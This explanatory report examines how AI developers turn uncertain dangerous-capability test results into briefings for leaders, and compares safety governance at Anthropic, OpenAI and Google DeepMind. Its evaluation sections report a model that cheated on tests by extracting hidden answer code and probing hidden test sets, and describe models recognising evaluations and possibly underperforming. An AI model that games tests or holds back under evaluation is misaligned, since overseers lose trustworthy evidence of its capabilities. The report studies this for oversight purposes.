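# How organisations communicate uncertain dangerous-capability findings to senior leadership

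## What is a dangerous-capability finding, and why is it uncertain?

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result, with its interpretation, about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could materially help cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test for such capabilities before release. Technical staff run the tests, sometimes alongside outside evaluators, and senior leaders decide whether to release the model and with what protections. By the time the results reach those leaders, many scores and transcripts have been condensed into a sentence or two about risk. The wording matters because the results are often ambiguous, and a company can play down a real danger or present a weak signal as certain.

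The tests concentrate on three areas. In biology and chemistry, developers test whether a model could give a person with little training the skills needed to make a weapon. In cyber security, they test whether it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The third area, automated AI research, is a less direct danger. A model that does the work of its developer's researchers could bring the next, stronger model sooner. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement) that this could leave less time to check each model before it helps to build its successor.

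A developer's safety framework is its published policy on capability thresholds, safeguards and who decides. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A system card is a document the developer publishes with a model, describing the tests it ran and what it concluded. A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer argues how large a risk its models pose.

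### From a test to a threshold

Testers begin with tasks that represent a step towards the harm, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols, breaking into a practice network or doing a piece of machine-learning engineering. They connect the model to a scaffold or harness, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. They then run the model on each task, usually more than once, score the attempts, and compare the scores with a human baseline, such as experts' scores on the same questions.

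The best-known measure of autonomous work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a single figure. METR first records how long skilled people take over each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve on which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

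p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model runs.

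The result then has to meet a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer sets in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards or other measures. Thresholds tend to describe real-world effects, which tests rarely measure directly. As Rodriguez describes it, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report placed its models below that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. METR also attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so even its central estimate does not show whether AI's own contribution had reached the threshold.

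Ruling out a dangerous capability means showing, with enough evidence, that a model is below the threshold. Often a company cannot show whether a model is above or below it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in that position. A developer makes a precautionary classification when it treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out. This is a decision about how to act under uncertainty and does not establish that the model is dangerous.

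### Where the doubt comes from

Test suites contain few tasks of the lengths that matter most. In mid-2026, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

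The human completion times are another source of error. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time of horizons shifted by less than 10% in every variation. This stability is reassuring for anyone forecasting the field as a whole, but of limited use to a company that must decide whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

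A low score can also reflect weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, time or extra training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting and the tools around them. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power on an answer. A tester on a modest budget may therefore be measuring a weaker system than a determined user could assemble. A model that refuses a dangerous request can also get the same score as one that is incapable of fulfilling it.

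A finding is also uncertain because success on a test task may not carry over to the real work that causing harm would require. METR lists differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin repeats in *Against the METR graph*: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes are seldom penalised. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, but OpenAI's internal data do suggest that real research is harder for models than the benchmark implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of its agents in October 2026 at 46% for research tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that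 serve models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes figures like these as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person, whereas METR times people on a fixed set of tasks. His argument that benchmarks err towards overstatement is still persuasive for automated research. No similar check exists for weapons, because nobody can compare a model's test scores with a record of real attempts. Tests can also understate what a model makes possible, since a person working with it may remove an obstacle that would have stopped the model alone.

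As models improve, they saturate tests, meaning they score so high that the tests no longer show whether they are below a threshold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that a really good model will score 100%, and so will an extremely good one. METR has a related problem because its fitted curve needs failures as well as successes. If a model solves the longest tasks in the suite, the data do not show where the curve falls, so h becomes an extrapolation. METR had already expanded its suite once when its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the larger version as nearly saturated.

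Replacing a saturated benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics in 2024 were shocked that GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost around $100,000, and argues that useful benchmarks become more expensive as models improve. Anthropic has at times surveyed its own researchers instead. Saturation removes one way of showing that a model is not dangerous, but does not itself show that the model is dangerous.

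A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" (METR, 2026). Such reasoning weakens the assumption, on which nearly all testing rests, that a model's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour elsewhere, although it does not prove that the model held anything back.

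A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because several of these defects can make a capable model fail but few can make an incapable model succeed. If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have been given a poor prompt, run out of time, refused, or recognised the test and held back. How much weaker the evidence from a failure is depends on how often the test would detect the ability in a model that had it, which a developer can try to estimate. A success shows that the model can do the task, but it takes further argument to show that this could lead to real harm. Testers also sometimes disagree about whether a model has succeeded.

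### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. On METR's usual harness, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

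METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | "About level with Claude Opus 4.6" |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | "Nearly two working weeks" |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | "Nearly seven working weeks, far above any rival" |

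The headlines at both extremes have some basis in the coverage. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put the low figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had reported at least 16 hours. The article also expressed the high figure in working weeks.

No scoring rule is plainly correct, because each depends on an assumption about what the model would have done had it not cheated, which nobody observed. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from about a day and a half of work to more than five years. Finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill relevant to cyber attack, so scoring the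 task as zero can hide a capability that a leader might care about. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still said it did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is, but a single adjective tends to merge the two. METR judged it unlikely that the model had crossed the threshold, but the test designed to measure this contributed very little to the judgement, and some of the evidence used instead came from OpenAI, whose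 model was under review. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the text, although METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

The statements "METR found the model below Critical" and "METR could not measure the model" are both true, but a leader who heard the first would probably have a different idea of how much further testing to pay for than a leader who heard the second.

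### A laboratory trial with two answers

The same difficulty arises in biology, in a more conventional experiment. Models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, but these tests don't show whether a novice in a laboratory would do better with a model's help. The few earlier hands-on studies tended to be short or to involve ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues tested the question in a randomised controlled trial with 153 people, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.) They were unusually careful by the field's standards, registering their design in advance, fixing the statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group, and using independent adjudicators.

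Of the participants with AI help, 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% of those without. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. When nearly everyone fails, an overall success rate has little power to detect help of any kind. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave novices no advantage, and it would be careless to conclude that AI made them worse.

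Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to performance on the individual tasks, which provided more information. The estimated success rate on a task with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other possible headlines are therefore "AI raises novices' success by 40%" and "the trial could not exclude a more than twofold benefit". The interval also includes the possibilities that AI had no effect (a ratio of 1) or reduced success (a ratio below 1). The analysis was also post hoc, meaning it was devised after the trial. Such analyses deserve less trust than those fixed beforehand because researchers can analyse the same data in many ways.

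The fairest short summary is probably that the trial found no clear benefit and was too small to rule out a moderate one. The summary should also include a date, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and a leader deciding about a model built in late 2026 cannot assume the result still applies. Whether an increase of 1.4 times would matter, if real, depends on where the developer has set its threshold, which cannot be determined from the trial.

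### Measurement in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had extended its test suite with more open-ended work and with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks ease the problem of saturation, at least for a while, because they give testers a better chance of finding the point at which a model begins to fail. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about one human working week, and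 that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures come through two news outlets, so they are best treated as approximate.

The open-ended tasks gave different results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, was unsurprised by the results, and thought much more work was needed.

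The new method relies more on opinion. Software can check whether a program runs, but METR's own employees judged whether a proposed evaluation was useful, and a developer who disliked their verdict could dispute it. The models' poor results are also weak evidence that they lack the capability. To rule out automated AI research on the basis of these results, a company would first have to show that the models lacked judgement, and that a better prompt or a larger budget would not have supplied it.

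## Who reports the finding, and who decides what it means?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in what their senior leaders receive along with the test results, and in whether anyone can block the leaders' decision. The companies set out their procedures in their safety frameworks, which can change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026, so a description a few months old may be wrong about who approves what.

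### Anthropic's capability reports

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic based its decisions on a Capability Report. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, required full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation and fine-tuning. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order the tests.

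Testers had to map the ways someone might use the model to cause harm and find strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that a realistic attacker could not get useful results from it, and forecast how much its scores might rise with further training. Staff then argued in a Capability Report that the model was far enough below the threshold, and made recommendations about deployment.

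The report went to the chief executive and the RSO, who made the final decision. On high-stakes questions they would probably ask experts inside and outside the company for comments before deciding, but on other questions comments served mainly to improve later assessments. If they chose to deploy the model, they had to send their decision, the report and any comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. The LTBT's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

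This procedure required Anthropic to make a precautionary classification if it could not show that a model was below the threshold, so an ambiguous result led to stronger safeguards. Its weakness was that the report was meant to argue for one conclusion. Testers who doubted that conclusion had to fit their doubts into the report or put them in the comments.

### Risk reports under version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced Capability Reports with risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders. The draft and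 the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or deploying the models. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with their decisions and the internal comments.

Unlike version 2.2, version 3.4 does not ask the drafters for a recommendation. The report has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks, but that conclusion is the company's. An expert who thinks Anthropic should wait can still say so in the internal comments, which are useful because they reach the people who oversee the two decision-makers as well as the decision-makers themselves. But one comment among many is easier to overlook than a recommendation with its own place in the report.

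The timing has also changed. Under version 2.2 the board and the LTBT received the file before deployment, whereas under version 3.4 they receive it after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. The two rules are not exactly parallel, because a risk report is not tied to a particular release, and many important decisions will therefore fall between reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, which it can do in a system card. The policy does not prescribe the same steps of drafting, comment and notification for these analyses, although the RSO must still approve the deployment. For internal deployments that no risk report would otherwise cover, the next report must discuss how Anthropic decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

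The RSO strongly influences how the company interprets a finding. The same person approves deployments, interprets unclear wording in the policy, oversees the policy's resources and receives reports that the company has broken it (staff can also send these to others). The policy does not require the RSO to be independent of the product teams, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive. The two jointly propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the LTBT.

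### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers

The board and the LTBT must approve a risk report only when a marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. This argument holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In every other case, the board and the LTBT receive information, and the chief executive and the RSO decide.

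In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund objected that version 3.0 still relied largely on self-reporting. Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact, and it had to seek independent review only under narrow conditions. They suggested that Anthropic could require its board to sign off on any model above a certain capability level.

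Anthropic has since met part of this objection. According to its change log, version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, lets the LTBT request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust is also entitled to regular briefings. These powers are worthwhile because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick agreeable ones. But they are not a veto, and version 3.4 does not include the board sign-off that Williams and Freund proposed.

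External review is required when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The review therefore comes too late to inform the original approval, though it may affect the next one. Anthropic intends to work towards having reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report.

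An outside opinion can arrive months after the report it assesses. METR published its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and state whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

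Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card from the day before the filing, Anthropic had assessed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as below the threshold but described that assessment as uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. But the rule on external review applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and it is unclear whether a forecast about future models triggers it. The timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind, since an earlier version of the filing had already warned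 that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Staff are another possible check on what the company publishes. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share the complete risk report with at least 200 employees, whereas previously everyone with regular clearance had to receive it. Other cleared staff now receive a version with minimal redactions. The company says some of the material is highly sensitive, but the change leaves fewer people able to compare the public report with the full one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review of its misalignment assessment, written by Claude, the company's own AI, which has little independence from the models under assessment.

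### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI puts a committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), between the testers and the people who decide. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework begins with automated tests. OpenAI chooses certain scores in advance, called indicator thresholds, as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff can follow up with slower work, such as having experts probe the model. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, whose members the company's leadership appoints.

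The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections they have built, and the SAG judges whether these reduce the risk enough. The SAG then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates), who make the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

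In the same document, OpenAI committed to recording the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so they should be able to find out if leaders do not follow the advice. But the recorded advice is the SAG's, which may differ from what the testers would have recommended. The framework also does not require leaders to explain in writing why they did not follow the advice, and its first version, from December 2023, allowed them to decide without the SAG's involvement.

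The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions from outside management. It can review them and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a further commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the framework's thresholds allowed it.

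That is a stronger power than Anthropic's LTBT has over an ordinary risk report. How well the committee uses it depends on what its members know, and company leadership briefs them on test results. If leaders have settled on a confident reading of an ambiguous result, the committee may have no reason to ask for the underlying evidence. OpenAI may have changed these roles since 2025.

### Google DeepMind's councils

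Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Staff then draw up a response plan. In the February 2025 version, corporate governance bodies review and approve the plan. The framework's examples of these bodies are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council.

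If a model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The appropriate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced capabilities in machine-learning research.

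The framework makes review a condition of release, but an outsider cannot tell which council would decide in a given case. The framework also does not specify what share of council members come from the product side, or what happens when a council and the testers disagree. It gives the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no part in these decisions.

### Recommendations, reasons and blocking power

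The table compares the commitments each company makes in these frameworks. A board can usually overrule or dismiss a chief executive regardless of the safety framework, so the last row covers only the blocking powers that the companies have set out specifically for these decisions.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025, with later undertakings) | Google DeepMind (February and September 2025) |
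|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes up the finding? | Subject-matter experts | Technical staff, in a Capabilities Report | Technical staff, in a response plan or safety case |
| Who recommends? | Nobody has this formal role | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a designate | A corporate governance body |
| What does the board see? | The report, the decisions and internal comments, after approval | Briefings, and any reports its safety committee demands | Not specified |
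| Must the company record the testers' own recommendation? | No, but internal comments go to the board and the LTBT | No, but it records the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning | No such rule |
| Must leaders give reasons for departing from it? | No, but the report must justify the risks | No such rule | No such rule |
| Who can block a decision from outside the product side? | The board and the LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major part | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Nobody specified |

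None of the three companies requires its leaders to answer the testers' advice in writing. Such a rule would add little work, since the people involved have already written long reports. But staff might soften their recommendations, or make them only in conversation, if each one required a written reply from the chief executive. Under the present rules, though, a board member who reads the final report may not be able to tell whether the testers agreed with it.

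### How the frameworks compare with other industries

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. They scored each company on all of them and published their reasoning for each score.

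Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the best existing practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Companies have the least excuse here, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor does not depend on unsolved scientific problems.

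Stelling and colleagues' governance criteria include a category for advisory and challenge functions, and two of their main findings concern whether anyone has the job of challenging management. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues add that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

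Anthropic's score of 75% probably overstates how much challenge its leaders face. The RSO approves the risk assessment jointly with the chief executive, and someone who shares in a decision is badly placed to challenge it. OpenAI's score of zero probably understates the challenge, because it covers one executive post and excludes the powers of the board's safety committee. The study scores board oversight separately.

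The researchers acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that they focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. Their results also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Still, the written text has some legal force. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It remains unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes one harder to prove.

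### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has stricter requirements for who does what. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for severe risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company handles these risks. Specific managers are responsible for the risks that arise in their areas. At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the company's risk management, and internal or external auditors give the board assurance that it is working.

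The executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for core business activities such as research or product development. This comes close to requiring an official challenger. Whether Anthropic's RSO would qualify depends on the officer's other duties, which the Responsible Scaling Policy does not limit. Anthropic may meet the requirement another way, since it has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, as Williams and Freund note.

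Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when they put a model on the European market. In it they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, including the safety margins they have allowed, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They must describe how they decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed to the decision, and supply any available reports from independent evaluators.

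This rule does more than the others to make leaders account for how they used a finding. But a company could probably comply by listing the meetings and approvals that led to a release, without mentioning that its testers had advised against it. The full report goes to a regulator, so the public may see a summary at most.

Neither the Code nor the company frameworks require an outside body to approve a release in advance. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for legislation that would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable. His proposal would also place independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. The two ideas depend on each other, because a regulator that saw only the finished report would know no more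 about the testers' doubts than a board does now.

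## What gets lost when a finding moves up an organisation?

A chief executive deciding on a release cannot read every test log, so other people read the logs and pass on their conclusions. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the loss of doubt when people pass on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. The recipient cannot check the conclusion and has to judge it by how far they trust the sender. If the recipient then summarises it for someone more senior, they start from the conclusion, and more of the doubt disappears.

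### One finding in four documents

Imagine that a developer tests whether a new model can break into company networks. In the hardest test, the model has to take control of a server on an undefended practice network. If it succeeds at least 20% of the time, which is the developer's alert level, staff must investigate whether it has reached the capability threshold. The model makes 20 attempts and succeeds twice. In nine of the 18 failures, it is still making progress when it reaches the time limit. The testers also use an old prompt, although one of them has just found a better one while working on an easier task.

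| Document | What the writer puts in it | Doubt the writer leaves out | The writer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log | All 20 attempts, with notes on the time limit and the prompt | None | The testers need the full record |
| Team memo | "The model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts (10%), below the alert level of 20%. A better prompt might raise the score." | Nine of the failures were unfinished runs | The team counted unfinished runs as failures for the previous model, and wants a fair comparison |
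| Executive summary | "At 10%, the model is below the alert level for cyber attack, though a better prompt might raise the score." | The 10% comes from only 20 attempts | The summary covers 30 tests in two pages, and percentages are easy to compare |
| CEO briefing | "Cyber: below threshold." | A better prompt might raise the score | The chief executive has 15 minutes and wants to know which areas need a decision |

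Any of these doubts could have changed the conclusion. If two of the nine unfinished runs would have succeeded with more time, the model would have reached the alert level. With only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 32%, so the true rate could be well above 20%. The briefing also turned a statement about a test score ("below the alert level") into a claim about what the model can do ("below threshold").

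The chief executive receives a judgement of likelihood with no indication of the confidence behind it, even though nobody in this chain lied and each writer could defend the omission. Asking "How sure are we?" may not help, because the person giving the briefing may have read only the executive summary. Small losses also compound, so if each of three writers keeps four caveats out of five, only about half reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Even if the word "probably" is kept, it may mislead, since experiments have found that readers interpret probability words differently.

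The same process can make a weak signal look certain. A writer who wanted stronger safeguards could reduce the same log to "The model can take over a company's server", leaving out the 18 failures and the fact that nobody was defending the network.

Leaders still need people to filter the evidence for them. March and Simon also wrote about bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and attention. A chief executive who read the logs for all 30 tests would have less time for the decision and would probably interpret them worse than the testers had. Few executives could tell whether an unfinished run had been close to success. Sending everything upward can also hide a problem, because a reader may miss the one important caveat among 50.

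A sensible rule would be to keep a doubt if it could change the decision. By that rule, the time limit in this example should be kept, because two more successes would have triggered an investigation. But to apply the rule, a writer has to know what the leader is deciding and which result would change the decision. Testers may not know what the leader is deciding, and the people who write the briefing may not know which result would matter.

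### Why senders hold back bad news

The writers in the example were trying to be brief, but psychologists have found that people are reluctant to pass on bad news even when brevity is no concern. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Earlier research supported the idea only indirectly, since participants may have been trying to make a good impression. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed their 1970 experiment to exclude other explanations, including the recipient's past behaviour towards the sender, the relationship between their roles, the sender's own connection with the message, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. They concluded that people hold back news simply because it is bad.

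Later researchers reproduced the effect in different settings. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People sent back more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders did not know the recipient, so fear of an angry boss cannot be the whole explanation. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good, which earlier work had emphasised. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls the effect robust, and the variety of settings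 supports him, despite the exception in Madrid.

Those experiments concern one person with one message. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that whole workforces can withhold information about problems. They proposed that employees can come to share a belief that speaking up is unwise, because of conditions in the organisation and the way they interpret those conditions together. They did not test this theory in the paper.

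Interviews give the theory some support. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) examined which concerns employees keep from their bosses and why. It was based on interviews with 40 full-time employees from various industries, who had held their jobs for four years on average, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. Morrison and Milliken report in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* that 85% of the people they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. They add that employees tend to expect speaking up to harm them and to change nothing. The belief that it would make no difference was the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's news page on the research.

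The 85% figure includes anyone who had ever felt this way, even once, so it does not measure the share of concerns that go unreported. The sense of futility may matter more than fear in AI companies, because it can arise even when management is not hostile. A tester who has seen careful caveats dropped from three briefings may stop writing them.

### Biased reports from software projects

Software projects provide the closest evidence on what people put in writing for their superiors. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Mark Keil, H. Jeff Smith and their co-authors summarise 14 of their studies. In one, they reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers and found bias in 60% of the reports. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which implies that over 40% of all reports made the project look better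 than it was and up to 20% made it look worse.

In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those who took more risks or had higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport. *Biased project status reports* describes a separate survey of 91 professionals in government agencies, who biased their reports more when projects were large, important and weakly controlled. Developing a new flagship model is a large and important project, though an AI company may have tighter controls.

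Researchers have also used experiments to study the decision to report. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage would follow if someone stayed silent about a failing project. Keil, Smith and colleagues, in *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, tested what might affect people's willingness to report bad news, including the organisation's climate. They note that senior managers sometimes take months or years to learn the full extent of a problem. In a comparison of 162 working professionals in the United States with 192 in Singapore, those from the United States, the more individualistic culture, were more sensitive to the organisation's climate, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

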